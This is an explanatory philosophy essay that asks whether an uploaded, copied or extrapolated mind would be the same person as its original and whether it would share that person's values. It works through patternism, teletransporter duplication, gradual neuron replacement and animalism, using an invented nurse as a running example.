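# What kind of thing a person is, and whether a mind extrapolated from a pattern would share human values

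## The two questions and the terms they need

Personal identity is the part of metaphysics concerned with what a person is and what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Western philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, often using cases that nobody could bring about, such as transplanting a brain from one skull to another, or a machine that destroys a traveller and assembles a duplicate elsewhere. Some people now seriously propose versions of these cases. Theos' *AI and the Afterlife*, a report from a British think tank on religion and society, groups two of them under "virtual immortality": chatbots that draw on a dead person's digital footprint, and mind uploading, the hoped-for digital copying of a person's brain.

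People who find such proposals attractive or alarming tend to ask two questions together. Would the thing in the computer be me, and would it want what I want? The answers can differ, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

### Same person, same values

Joan Tilley, an invented district nurse of 58, cares about her younger brother Alan, about telling patients the truth even when they would rather not hear it, and about the salt marsh behind her house. These are her values, meaning what she cares about for its own sake, as shown in her choices, feelings and considered judgement. Joan also gives a tenth of her pay to a flood charity, but only as a means of getting help to flooded families, which is what she values. She doesn't know that the charity wastes her money. If she found out, she would stop giving, but her values would stay the same.

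Suppose a machine builds an atom-for-atom copy of Joan in the next room. The copy wakes up caring about Alan, candour and the marsh as strongly as Joan does, and with the same exceptions. For at least the first few minutes, the two women would give the same answer to any question about what matters. Yet they seem to be two different people who share the same values. If Joan stubs her toe, the copy does not limp, and if Joan dies that evening, a woman has died, however much comfort Alan takes in the copy's survival.

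The reverse case can happen without a machine. At 59 Joan joins a strict religious order, comes to think of candour as a form of pride, loses interest in the marsh and stops answering Alan's letters. Alan may complain that she is not the person he grew up with. He means that she has changed, which can be true only if she is still Joan. So she is one person with different values before and after her conversion.

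A philosopher can dispute either verdict. Patternism, the view that a person is a pattern and survives wherever that pattern continues, gives some reason to call the copy Joan as well. But a patternist and an opponent can agree about everything the copy cares about and still disagree about whether she is Joan, so learning more about her values would not settle the dispute.

### Numerical identity and exact similarity

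The word "same" has two senses here. Brenner's *Personal Ontology* defines numerical identity as the relation each thing has to itself and to nothing else. Peter Parker is numerically identical with Spider-Man because they are one man. Qualitative identity, or exact similarity, holds between things that share all their properties. Two new coins from the same die come close to it.

Numerical identity is transitive, so if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. If the machine built two copies of Joan, one in the kitchen and the other in the garden, they could not both be numerically identical with her, because they would then have to be identical with each other. Both could be exactly similar to her, since any number of things can be exactly alike. Numerical identity over time also doesn't require much similarity. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), the standard example is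 a woman of 50 and the girl she was at 15, who are one person although the woman may resemble the girl in very few respects.

Having the same values is a kind of similarity, and it comes in degrees. Joan can share her values with a thousand other people, and she can stop sharing them with her past self. An observer could test for shared values, at least roughly, by watching what the copy does when honesty would put her at a disadvantage. Numerical identity is much harder to test. The copy will sincerely say that she is Joan, but an exact duplicate would say so whether or not it was true, so her saying it is no evidence that she is.

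Much of the influential recent work on personal identity assumes that a person can be in only one place at a time. *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2020) reports a series of studies in which people consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. The result counts against philosophers who rest the assumption on common sense. It does not make identity itself any less strict, because someone who calls both copies Joan still has to explain how the Joan in the kitchen and the Joan in the garden are one thing. Perhaps a person can be in several places at once, as a novel can be in many libraries, but that is a substantial claim about what persons are and needs its own argument.

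### What we are, and what it takes to persist

Olson (2015), in *What Does it Mean to Say That We Are Animals?*, counts at least half a dozen more or less unrelated problems under the label "personal identity", and complains that one can read a long discussion of the subject without learning which of them it is about. Two of these problems matter most for Joan. The first, "What are we?", is about our basic nature, including whether we are material, whether we have parts, and where our boundaries lie. The second, the persistence question, is about what it takes for someone to go on existing from one time to another. It has received the most attention in recent decades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*.

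The rival answers to the two questions look quite different. Brenner's list of prominent answers to the persistence question includes psychological continuity (overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at different times), physical continuity, some mixture of the two, and sameness of soul. Others hold that people do persist but that there is no informative condition for persistence. Philosophers have answered "What are we?" by saying that we are animals (a view called animalism), brains, objects that our bodies constitute without being identical to us, souls, compounds of soul and body, or bundles of mental states, and a few say that we do not exist.

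Olson, an animalist, thinks that treating the two questions as one biases the debate. He uses the example of a brain transplant. If surgeons put Joan's brain into another woman's head, the patient who wakes will remember Joan's childhood and ask for Alan, which suggests that Joan has a new body. This supports psychological continuity and is awkward for anyone who thinks Joan is an animal, since the animal seems to have stayed behind with an empty skull. But defenders of psychological continuity still need to explain what kind of thing Joan is if she can move between bodies. Olson argues that every candidate faces grave objections, many of which these defenders never address. One can accept his point without being an animalist. It applies with more force to uploading, where anyone who believes that Joan could be flesh at one time and software later should be able to say what kind of thing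 can be both.

Philosophers dispute even what "What are we?" means. Duncan, in *Animalism is Either False or Uninteresting (Perhaps Both)*, argues that merely saying we are identical to animals hardly answers the question, because people who accept this disagree about nearly everything else. Some of them hold that we have immaterial souls, some that we persist by psychological continuity, and some that we could survive without a body. He prefers to read the question as asking what we are essentially, or perhaps fundamentally. Brenner resists "essentially" because a thing might be a soul now and something else later, so knowing what it is would not reveal what it must be. Duncan is right at least that telling Joan she is an animal does not tell her whether she would survive an upload, since she also needs to know what an animal can survive.

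Brenner restricts "we" to living human beings, and he sees no reason to assume that all persons are the same kind of thing. A sentient computer might be a person and yet differ in kind from us. An uploaded Joan could therefore be a person with Joan's values without being Joan or the kind of thing Joan is.

### Three kinds of extrapolation and four minds

A pattern here is an arrangement of parts and their causal relations that could exist in different matter. The original is the person or animal the pattern comes from. An extrapolated mind is the result of running a pattern forward, filling it in from partial records, or improving it. These three operations can go wrong in different ways.

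Let *s* be the state of Joan's brain at a moment, *i* the input it receives from her body and surroundings, and *F* the rule that gives the next state. **Running a pattern forward** means computing *F*(*s*, *i*), using the result as the new *s*, and repeating. An emulation is a computer model that does this, reproducing a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal workings. An emulation of Joan needs her neuron configuration as *s*. This is the full physical state of her brain's cells and connections, including the wiring, the strengths of the connections, the properties of the cells and their current activity. A connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses, is only part of that. The emulation can diverge from Joan because the scan recorded *s* inaccurately, because the modellers got *F* wrong, or because *i* differs, as it does from the first second for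 the atom-for-atom copy in the next room.

**Filling in from partial records** starts from the traces a mind has left. Joan has written to Alan every week for thirty years, and someone uses those letters to build a replica, a system fitted to a person's words or choices without copying how the brain works. Many different minds could have written the same letters. Joan has never told Alan that she once lied to a dying patient and would do it again, so a replica that matches every letter may be stricter about honesty than she is. The builder has to fill in whatever the letters leave out, perhaps from what nurses of her age are generally like.

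**Improving a pattern** means changing it on purpose. The kind of improvement that matters most for values is idealisation, which means working out what someone would want with more knowledge, better reasoning or more time to reflect. The idealised Joan knows about the flood charity and has stopped giving to it. She has also had a thousand years to think about whether a marsh can matter for its own sake, and it is far from obvious what she would conclude. The emulation and the replica are meant to match facts about what Joan is like and what she would do in given circumstances. An idealised Joan also depends on someone's choice of what counts as better reasoning and when the reflection should stop.

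The operations mix in practice. Any gaps in a brain scan need to be filled before anyone can run it, and an idealised Joan could start from the emulation or, less promisingly, from the letters.

These definitions don't require the pattern to be human. The fourth mind to compare with Joan is a sanctuary chimpanzee whose brain engineers alter until it reasons, plans and talks as well as she does. This is also improvement, but of a non-human pattern, so "the same values" can mean two things. We can compare the altered chimpanzee with its earlier self and ask whether it still cares about rank, grooming partners and figs. We can also compare it with Joan and ask whether a mind as intelligent as hers would come to care about what humans care about. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the other. It is also unclear whether engineers could raise the chimpanzee's intelligence without changing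 anything it cares about.

Of the four, only the emulation and the idealised Joan have any plausible claim to be Joan. The replica has none of her brain's workings, and nobody would mistake the chimpanzee for her. But all four raise a question about values, which is a practical reason to keep that question separate from the question of identity.

### What philosophers believe

The best figures on philosophers' opinions come from a survey run through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Most of those invited (6,112) held regular posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States; the rest worked elsewhere and published in English. Everyone received the questions on personal identity and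 on the teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter. The question on uploading went only to a random sixth of respondents and to anyone who volunteered to answer additional questions.

| Question | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Personal identity (about 1,610 answers) | psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 26.6% |
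| Teletransporter (about 1,580) | survival 35.2%, death 40.1%, other 24.8% |
| Mind uploading (about 1,020) | survival 27.5%, death 54.2%, other 18.4% |

The figures in the top row add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. On the further-fact view, a person's persistence consists in something beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as a soul.

The psychological view is the most popular by a clear margin, yet most of those who answered the uploading question said that uploading would be death. Some philosophers who hold the psychological view evidently doubt that an upload would preserve a person's psychology, or think the continuity must run through a living brain. The correlations Bourget and Chalmers found fit this. Belief in surviving an upload correlates strongly with belief in surviving the teletransporter (0.65) and much less with the psychological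 view (0.36). Its correlation with willingness to attribute consciousness to AI systems is also 0.36, so at least part of the doubt about uploading probably concerns whether a computer could have a mind at all.

The wording does not distinguish between these grounds. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the uploading item as "brain replaced by digital emulation", with survival and death as the main answers. "Death" therefore covers both people who expect no mind in the machine and people who expect a mind very like the original's that belongs to somebody else. Someone with the second view could consider Joan dead and still expect her emulation to keep defending the marsh. None of the hundred questions was about the emulation's values.

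Selection bias seems to have had little effect on the uploading result. With skipped questions counted, 49.4% of everyone who saw the question chose death, compared with 51.7% of those who received it as part of their compulsory set. Adjusting for gender and specialism gives 51.9%. However, the sample leans heavily towards the analytic tradition, with which 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents identified.

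Opinion on the teletransporter shifted slightly between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. Among comparable departments, counting only single answers, survival led death by 36.2% to 31.1% in 2009 and by 36.0% to 34.3% in 2020.

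## The view that a person is a pattern

Anyone who expects to survive the teletransporter must think that a person can survive without her original matter. Patternism explains how. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, states the view most plainly in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), which contrasts body identity with pattern identity. Body identity defines a person by the stuff her body is made of, so only continuity of that stuff can preserve her. Pattern identity defines her as the pattern and process going on in her head and body, whatever machinery supports them. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," Moravec writes. "The rest is mere jelly." He wanted people to move their minds into computers so that superintelligent machines would not leave them behind.

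### The turnover of matter

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reaches a similar view from biology in *Who am I + What am I* (2023). Most cells turn over within weeks, he says, and even long-lived cells such as neurons exchange their molecules. He therefore can't be just the collection of molecules in his body and brain, since he consists of different stuff from a month ago. Only the way the stuff is arranged persists, and even that slowly changes. He compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream" as it passes over rocks, because the pattern can last for years although the water changes every millisecond.

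Kurzweil overstates the turnover, since a neuron keeps most of its DNA for life, but he needs only the weaker claim that Joan could outlast any particular molecule in her. That claim refutes the view that Joan is the molecules she has today, but it gives no reason to think she is a pattern rather than an animal. Horses also exchange their matter, and nobody concludes that a horse could live on as software. An animalist can say that Joan is an organism, and that organisms take in and expel matter throughout their lives.

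Kurzweil himself hesitates over the conclusion patternists usually want. He imagines engineers telling him that they have copied him into a more durable body and no longer need the old one. He would object, because the copy is someone whose existence he might never have known about. So copying him and then destroying the original would be the end of him. He thinks gradual replacement would have the same result. Yet nature already replaces his matter gradually, which suggests that he is ending all the time. He leaves the puzzle open. One of his premises must be rejected, and patternists and their critics disagree about which.

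### When a pattern is real

The view that a person is a pattern raises the question of when a pattern is real. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test in *Real Patterns* (1991), although his own question was whether beliefs exist. He describes six pictures of 900 dots each, all printed by a program that repeats ten black dots followed by ten white, with different amounts of random noise. Any of the pictures can be transmitted by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. A picture with little noise can be transmitted in fewer bits by giving the rule for the repeating dots and then listing the exceptions. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

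His second example, from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, is closer to a person. The game runs on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours among its eight stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. An arrangement of five cells called a glider reappears after four ticks one square further along the diagonal, though no cell has moved. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid with far less work than someone who computes every cell, though stray debris may occasionally break the glider and make the prediction wrong. If Joan is like a glider, she can survive having her matter replaced, and she is as real as anything that supports such predictions.

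Many different patterns can pass this test, however. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. One uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, the other uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors, and both get rich. Neither has to be wrong. Joan's brain likewise contains many real patterns, from the firing of every cell up to the coarse "kind, blunt, fond of marshes", and a patternist needs to say which of them she is. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes the stricter criterion that a short program must be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. This criterion might help decide whether a computer is running Joan's pattern at all, but it would not identify which pattern has to continue for her to survive.

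Moravec is relaxed about the choice. He thinks mathematicians could rewrite the program that simulates a person until no step matched any step in the original, and the person would remain because the two programs are equivalent. He also proposes a gentler method of transfer, in which a wearable computer monitors its owner for years, learns to predict her every response and takes over her life in a mechanical body when she dies. That machine is only a replica, so someone who thinks Joan is a pattern of causal relations in her brain should reject this method.

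### Coarse copies in other brains

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks that people already carry copies of one another. In *The Deep Interconnectedness of Human Souls*, Hofstadter (2009) uses "soul" to mean a self, without the religious associations, and compares it to a picture that a screen can show with hundreds of coarse pixels or millions of fine ones. He thinks other people's brains hold copies of a person, some detailed and some very crude. Hofstadter's wife Carol died suddenly in 1993. Cass, reviewing Hofstadter's book *I Am a Strange Loop*, reports his claim that when he brings her strongly to mind, his copy of her self becomes active.

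In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter*, Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008) suggested to Hofstadter that such a copy might be only a mechanism for predicting what others will do. He replied that the pattern is the soul itself wherever it exists in enough detail, and that there is no sharp line between simulating a complex thing and realising it.

After a lifetime with Joan, Alan knows exactly what she would say about a doctor who hides a diagnosis. Then he hides a diagnosis from his own wife. He has used a model of Joan's values without holding them. Joan's candour makes her speak up, while Alan's copy of it only lets him predict accurately what she would do. A patternist especially should care about this difference in causal role. Hofstadter could answer, correctly, that people in long marriages begin to act from each other's values, but Alan could come to share all of Joan's values and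 still be Alan. Numerical identity, unlike similarity, also doesn't come in degrees, so a copy of Joan with one-twentieth of her detail is not one-twentieth of the way to being her. Hofstadter's claim is more plausible as an account of how much of Joan would be left in the world after her death than as an account of her surviving it.

He does not want to extend the idea as Kurzweil does. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he finds the prospect of uploading repugnant, and that a soul would go mad without a complex world and other souls to share it with.

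### The teletransporter

In the version of the teletransporter that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, a scanner records the traveller's body and sends the information to another planet at the speed of light. Goldwater (2021) calls this faxing in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, since only information makes the journey. Moravec's version identifies the traveller's atoms and removes them one by one. Suppose Joan uses it to travel to Mars. On the body-identity view, the machine kills her and builds a double, whereas on the pattern-identity view, she travels along the beam and is never destroyed.

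The woman on Mars remembers Joan's childhood and finishes the letter to Alan that Joan had begun. Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023) considers the parallel case of uploading and gives two premises for the optimistic verdict that the person survives. The first is that a person is her mind, and continuity of thought, memory and character links her to her past. The second is that mental states are states of a computation, and a computation does not depend on its medium, just as "Roses are red" carries the same information in ink and in Morse code. If both premises hold, Joan survives when a machine continues her computation. Gäb accepts neither this argument nor its opposite. He thinks a thing could be exactly like him without being him, and he wants to know whether its experiences would be his. A patternist will answer that once we know everything about the pattern, there is nothing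 more to find out, but Gäb doubts this.

Moravec himself raises an awkward case in which nobody switches on the receiver, so Joan is dead. But the transmitter does the same thing to her on every successful trip, so it seems to kill her every time. The patternist can fairly answer that burning a manuscript destroys the novel only if no other copy exists, although the fire does the same thing to the paper either way.

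Moravec says that a person is a pattern and a process, but the beam to Mars carries only a description of Joan. No process runs in the beam, so nothing in it is thinking on the way. He ought to say that Joan stops existing when the transmitter takes her apart and resumes when the receiver has finished rebuilding her. Perhaps a person can have a gap in her existence, as an adjourned game of chess can.

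### Two receivers

Suppose now that two receivers pick up the signal, one on Mars and one on Venus. The duplication objection uses the transitivity of identity against patternism:

1. The women on Mars and Venus come from the same scan and have the same pattern. So if having Joan's pattern makes one of them identical with Joan, it makes the other identical with Joan as well.
2. If both are identical with Joan, they are identical with each other.
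3. They are not identical with each other, since one could die while the other lived.
4. So having Joan's pattern is not enough to make someone Joan.

Nothing favours either woman over the other, so it seems that neither is Joan. But whether the woman on Mars is Joan should depend only on how she is connected with Joan, and the receiver on Venus doesn't affect that connection. So if she isn't Joan when the Venus receiver is on, she isn't Joan after an ordinary trip, when it is off.

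In a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to illustrate the problem. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his brain's configuration into an android. He expects to wake up as the android. Instead he gets off the scanning table as ill as before, and goes into exile on the moon while the android takes over his legal identity. Schneider considers repairing patternism by also requiring a person to follow a continuous path through space and time, which the sick man does and the android doesn't. But this requirement also rules out every kind of uploading as a way to survive, so it doesn't help the people who most want patternism to be true.

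Moravec's own reply relies on the distinction between types and tokens. If the sentence "I am not jelly" is printed in a thousand books, there is one message, the type, and a thousand printed tokens of it. In the same way, the women on Mars and Venus would be two tokens of one Joan. As Goldwater points out, this is consistent with the logic of identity. Two copies of *Moby Dick* are different objects, and neither is identical with the novel, but both are copies of it.

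The reply works well for the instant of arrival. After that the two women start to differ, and Moravec says that they become two people. On his view, nobody would die if one of them were killed immediately, but killing one after a year would be the murder of a unique human being. However, Joan would also have changed in a year at home. If a year's change is enough to make the woman on Mars a different person from the woman on Venus, it is hard to see why Joan at 59 is the same person as Joan at 58. Moravec partly accepts this, since he describes an out-of-date backup as a slightly different person from its owner. Most people would rather say that Joan at 59 is Joan because she developed gradually out of Joan at 58, but the objection still applies, because the women on Mars and Venus both developed gradually out of Joan too.

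Another reply is that a mind can split into several descendants with an equal claim to their common ancestor. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who both write in favour of uploading, suggest this briefly at the end of *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2016), a paper on a different argument. Nobody then has to choose between Mars and Venus. But if each descendant is strictly identical with Joan, step 2 applies to them as before. If each merely descends from her, Joan has two successors and is neither of them. Parfit concluded from such cases that identity is not what matters in survival, and a patternist who agrees has to stop saying that the copy is literally the original. Branching also causes practical difficulties, since it is unclear which woman has to keep Joan's promise to spend Christmas with Alan, or which may live in her one house.

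On the philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer view, the further premise about the Venus receiver is false. A later person is Joan if she continues Joan closely enough and more closely than any rival does. A single copy on Mars is therefore Joan, but a copy with the healthy original still beside her is not, and if two copies tie, neither is. Suppose surgeons scan Joan at noon without harming her and start the copy next door, and Joan dies at one o'clock. If the copy becomes Joan at that moment, she does so because of a death in another room. Goldwater reports that the philosopher David Chalmers calls this sort of dependence "unacceptably extrinsic". A boy can become the tallest in his class because a taller boy moves away, but being Joan doesn't seem to depend on other people in that way. A defender of the view can insist that it does, but then it is hard to see why anyone on the operating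 table should care so much about remaining the same person.

Branching seems the best of these replies, because it gives the patternist everything except the strict sense of "same".

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Moravec also described an operation that many opponents of the teletransporter find easier to accept. A robot surgeon scans a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models them, and gives the patient, who is awake, a button that switches between the clump and the program. When she can't tell the difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. In a later, longer version in *After Life* (Moravec 1989), the surgeon works down layer by layer until its hand rests in an empty skull, and the patient never loses her train of thought.

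The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* treats cochlear and retinal implants as small, real cases of the same thing. These implants show that a nervous system can work with an artificial part, but they supply the brain with signals about sound and light and don't take over any of the patient's judgement.

Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that a person would survive uploading, and Goldwater sets out this argument in order to reject it. In the argument, surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. Dave survives each replacement, through to the hundredth month. The rate doesn't seem to matter, so he would also survive if the surgeons took a few hours, or a few seconds. Instant destructive uploading is the limiting case, in which they replace the whole brain at once, and Dave should survive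 that as well.

Wiley and Koene extend this reasoning to scan-and-copy, in which technicians preserve a brain, slice and scan it, and build a new one from the data. They address people who think that gradual replacement saves Joan but scan-and-copy kills her, even if both produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. Their argument moves first from gradual replacement to instantaneous replacement of every neuron, and then from instantaneous replacement to scan-and-copy.

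Wiley and Koene first argue that distance is irrelevant to whether a person survives. Scan-and-copy puts the new brain across the room, but replacement also involves distance, though less obviously, because an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces. It sits perhaps 10 to 100 microns away, and over billions of neurons these distances add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. If distance mattered, there would have to be either a cutoff between survival and death, or a blend, in which two brains with identical atoms contain different proportions of Joan because one was built further away. Wiley and Koene find both options absurd.

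The second step applies the same dilemma to speed. "Gradual" replacement would be faster than it sounds. Surgeons working around the clock would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish in 100 days, and a million a second to finish in one day. A cutoff somewhere along that scale looks arbitrary, and a blend looks no better than it did for distance. So slow replacement, instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy should all be judged the same way.

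The step about distance is convincing, since it is hard to believe that a few metres could be fatal. The step about speed is easier to dispute. Goldwater says that replacing parts and transmitting information are different kinds of process at any speed. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit, for example, does not fax it. By the same reasoning, a Joan with a silicon brain is a cyborg, and nothing has been uploaded. Instantaneous replacement is hard to classify this way, because it leaves no old brain for the new parts to join. In the slow procedure, each device joins a brain that is still mostly Joan's and works alongside it before the next neuron is replaced. A critic can say that this overlap keeps Joan alive, and that speed matters only because replacing neurons too quickly removes the overlap. The boundary would be vague but not arbitrary, since it would depend on how long a new part takes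 to start working with the rest of the brain.

Wiley and Koene anticipate an appeal to vagueness, as in the puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand. They reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas here people dispute whether the two ends differ at all. That is true, but the critic has a separate reason to think they differ, since a scan can leave the original alive and awake. Wiley and Koene answer that engineers could also design an in-place procedure that left the biological brain unharmed. The critic should then say that this procedure would be copying too, even though it happened inside one skull.

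Their other main argument is parsimony. If the finished brains are the same atom for atom, no measurement of them could show that one is Joan and the other isn't, so proponents see no reason to believe in the difference. But an object's history often settles which object it is. Even if a forger matched a painting down to the atom, a camera running in the studio would still show which canvas the painter had touched. Goldwater assumes that a copy can preserve a novel but not a painting. The two sides disagree about whether people are like novels or paintings in this respect, and the match between the brains cannot settle that.

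Even a complete proof that gradual replacement is equivalent to copying would not settle whether a person survives both or neither. Wiley and Koene acknowledge this, and favour survival because people already treat many copies of a song as one song. Kurzweil accepted much the same equivalence and inferred that gradual replacement would be the end of him.

### Whether a program could write to Alan

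Uploading, like faxing in Goldwater's comparison, transmits only information, so a person could survive it only if she were an abstract object, something that can have many instances at once, as a novel does. On most theories of personal identity, she is a concrete particular. Abstract objects also seem to be the wrong kind of thing to be a person, since they have no location and never do anything. Olson, whose argument Goldwater reports, says they therefore cannot love anyone or even change, but Joan changes and loves her brother. Parfit thought that one could not love a type as one loves a person. Schneider argues elsewhere in *Artificial You* that a program is abstract in the way an equation is, and that a mind is not.

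Goldwater takes no position on whether people are abstract, but he thinks these objections can be answered. People love symphonies as well as performances of them. Authors revise novels, so some abstract objects change. And if an abstract Joan cannot literally write a letter, the body that embodies her can, and we may credit her with it. Similarly, someone who believes she is an immaterial soul says "I can run fast", knowing that only her body runs.

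The comparison with the soul is weaker than it looks. A believer in souls can say that the body does the running and the soul does the thinking. But if Joan is abstract, her brain has to do the thinking. Something in her skull then worries about Alan and enjoys the marsh, and it would be strange to deny that this something is Joan.

A patternist can avoid the difficulty by saying that Joan is a running instance of the program. An instance is concrete. It has a place and a date, and it can cause a hand to pick up a pen, just as a performance can be too loud although a symphony, strictly speaking, cannot. This answers the objection about abstract objects but brings back the one about copies. Performances of the same symphony in Leeds and Vienna are different performances, even if both orchestras follow the score exactly. Similarly, if Joan is the process now running in her brain, an emulation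 of her seems to be a second process, and the teletransporter seems to end the first.

The patternist needs a single process that passes from one piece of matter to another, as a glider passes across the grid. A good example is Moravec's computer that shifts a program from processor to processor while the program runs. Gradual replacement might carry Joan's mind over in that way. It is harder to claim this for a scan that sits in storage for a month before anyone starts it. Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, finds problems with every candidate for what an uploaded person would be, including patterns. He also doubts that copying someone's mental states to a computer could move her into it, whatever kind of thing we are now.

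### How much of the pattern can change

If Joan were her exact pattern, she would stop existing as soon as it changed, so every patternist has to allow some change. One option is to choose a core that must stay the same, and what she cares about is an obvious candidate. The same person would then always have the same core values by definition. But this would mean that Joan died when she joined the religious order at 59, and that her brother Alan, who complains that she never writes, should be grieving for her instead.

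The other option is to require only that each stage grow out of the one before. Kurzweil says that his pattern changes slowly and continuously, and Wiley and Koene accept that an eighty-year-old may have survived from childhood with nothing left of his childhood psychology. This fits ordinary life much better. It also sets no limit on the total change, so an emulation could be Joan by this standard after losing every value she now has. Schneider warns that after too many enhancements the person who remains may not be you, but patternism alone does not determine how many is too many.

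Moravec expects the changes to be large. An uploaded Joan could think a thousand times faster, fast enough to weigh whether to catch a cup while it was falling. She would edit her program to delay the boredom this caused. As her thoughts grew more complex, she would need more short-term memory, and she would need more long-term memory because a month would feel like most of a century. Later she would trade memories and skills with other people, until most of what she remembered had happened to someone else. None of these edits is meant to change her values, but it is hard to believe that her attachment to one salt marsh would survive all of them intact. Moravec thinks that in the very long run competition shapes every mind that lasts, and that whether the minds began as human beings or as machines will make no difference to the outcome.

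Long before that, whoever builds the emulation must decide which details of Joan to keep. Dennett observes that people sometimes copy a pattern exactly, sometimes keep the amount of noise but not its details, and sometimes remove the noise, depending on what they want the copy for. An engineer who records Joan as honest, with a few random lapses, has captured a real pattern and can predict her well. But the engineer would be wrong to count her lie to the dying patient as one of those random lapses, because she would tell it again.

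## The view that a person is an animal or a brain

How much detail an engineer keeps about Joan may matter to her survival if she is a pattern, but not if she is an animal, because a scanner only records facts about an animal and doesn't move it. *An Argument for Animalism* (Olson 2003) defends the view that each of us is numerically identical with a human organism. This view allows for people who are not animals, such as gods or intelligent computers. It also allows that a human animal may not be a person throughout its life. A patient in a persistent vegetative state has lost the mental capacities that usually define a person, but if Olson is right, the patient still exists because the same animal is still there.

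Olson concedes that the view is unpopular. Plato, Descartes, Locke, Hume and Kant all denied it, and in 2003 he guessed that nine in ten philosophers writing about personal identity also denied it, openly or by implication. He thinks denying it creates more problems than they realise.

### The thinking animal

Suppose Joan is sitting in a chair, wondering what to write to Alan. Applied to her, Olson's argument runs:

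1. There is a human animal in Joan's chair.
2. Any human animal in Joan's chair is thinking.
3. Anything that is thinking in Joan's chair is Joan.
4. So there is a human animal that is Joan.

One argument that a person is an animal has three premises: there is a human animal in Joan's chair, every human animal in her chair is thinking, and anything thinking in her chair is Joan. These premises entail that Joan is a human animal, so anyone who thinks she is not an animal has to reject at least one of them.

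Hardly anyone denies that there is an animal in the chair. Idealists deny it because they don't believe in material objects. Some other philosophers deny it because they think nothing can survive the loss of a part, and an organism constantly sheds particles. But if there are no animals, Joan can't be something that an animal constitutes, and most of the other things she might be don't exist either.

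Dualists deny that the animal thinks, because they hold that no material thing can. Materialists who deny it need another reason. Sydney Shoemaker argues that mental states have characteristic causes and effects, and that only something that persists by psychological continuity can have states with those causes and effects. Organisms don't persist in that way, so they can't have mental states. But this argument applies to every organism. A dog would then be no more sentient than a tree, strictly speaking, and something else in the same place would feel the dog's pain. Olson asks what could stop a healthy human animal from using its brain to think. To accept Shoemaker's answer, we would have to trust a theory of mental states over the ordinary observation that such an animal thinks.

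Someone who accepts that the animal exists and thinks can still hold that there are two thinkers in the chair, Joan and the animal. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that we count two things as one for everyday purposes when they overlap as closely as a person and her animal. On this account, Olson's wife counts as having one husband, even though she is married both to him and to an animal. The larger difficulty is that Joan has no way to tell which of the two thinkers she is. If she thinks "I am the person and not the animal", the animal wrongly thinks the same about itself, on the same evidence.

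In reply, Harold Noonan proposes that "person" applies only to things that persist by psychological continuity, and that "I" refers only to persons. On this view, when the animal thinks "I am a person", it is thinking about Joan, and the thought is true. The animal is no longer mistaken, but it is still as intelligent and self-aware as Joan and yet does not count as a person. Olson objects that being a person would then have no psychological or moral significance.

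### The transplant objection

Opponents of animalism also argue from the brain transplant. In a more exact version of the case, surgeons remove the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that thought and memory depend on, from two women, Joan and Ruth, and put Joan's into Ruth's head. Joan seems to go with her cerebrum. No animal goes with it, because a cerebrum is an organ, and Joan's body may still be breathing on the operating table if its lower brain is intact. Nothing can be separated from itself, so they conclude that Joan is not the animal left behind, and wasn't before the operation either.

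An animalist has to say that Ruth wakes up with a new cerebrum, many false memories of growing up with Alan, and Joan's candour and love of the marsh. On this view, she is still Ruth, though her values have changed completely. The breathing body on the table is Joan, who no longer cares about anything. Few other views separate a person so sharply from her values.

The objection relies on the principle that anyone psychologically continuous with Joan is Joan. Olson (2016), in *The Remnant-Person Problem*, points out that most of his opponents already reject this principle. If surgeons put half of Joan's cerebrum into Ruth and half into a third woman, both would be continuous with Joan, but they couldn't both be her, for the same reason as in the duplication objection to patternism. So these opponents need an exception to their principle, and the animalist asks for another. But the logic of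 identity requires the opponents' exception, while nothing comparable requires one when there is a single recipient.

Olson also tries to explain why people are so sure that Joan would go with her cerebrum. In real life, whoever has Joan's mind is always the same animal as Joan, so her mind is conclusive evidence of who she is. He thinks people then trust this evidence in an imaginary case where it is misleading. Parfit thought this a weak defence, because someone who believed that people persist by keeping their fingerprints could explain away every counterexample in the same way, since people with the same brain nearly always have the same fingerprints. Parfit was right that rival criteria need testing where they conflict. Olson's explanation shows how the intuition could be mistaken, but he needs the thinking-animal argument to show that it is.

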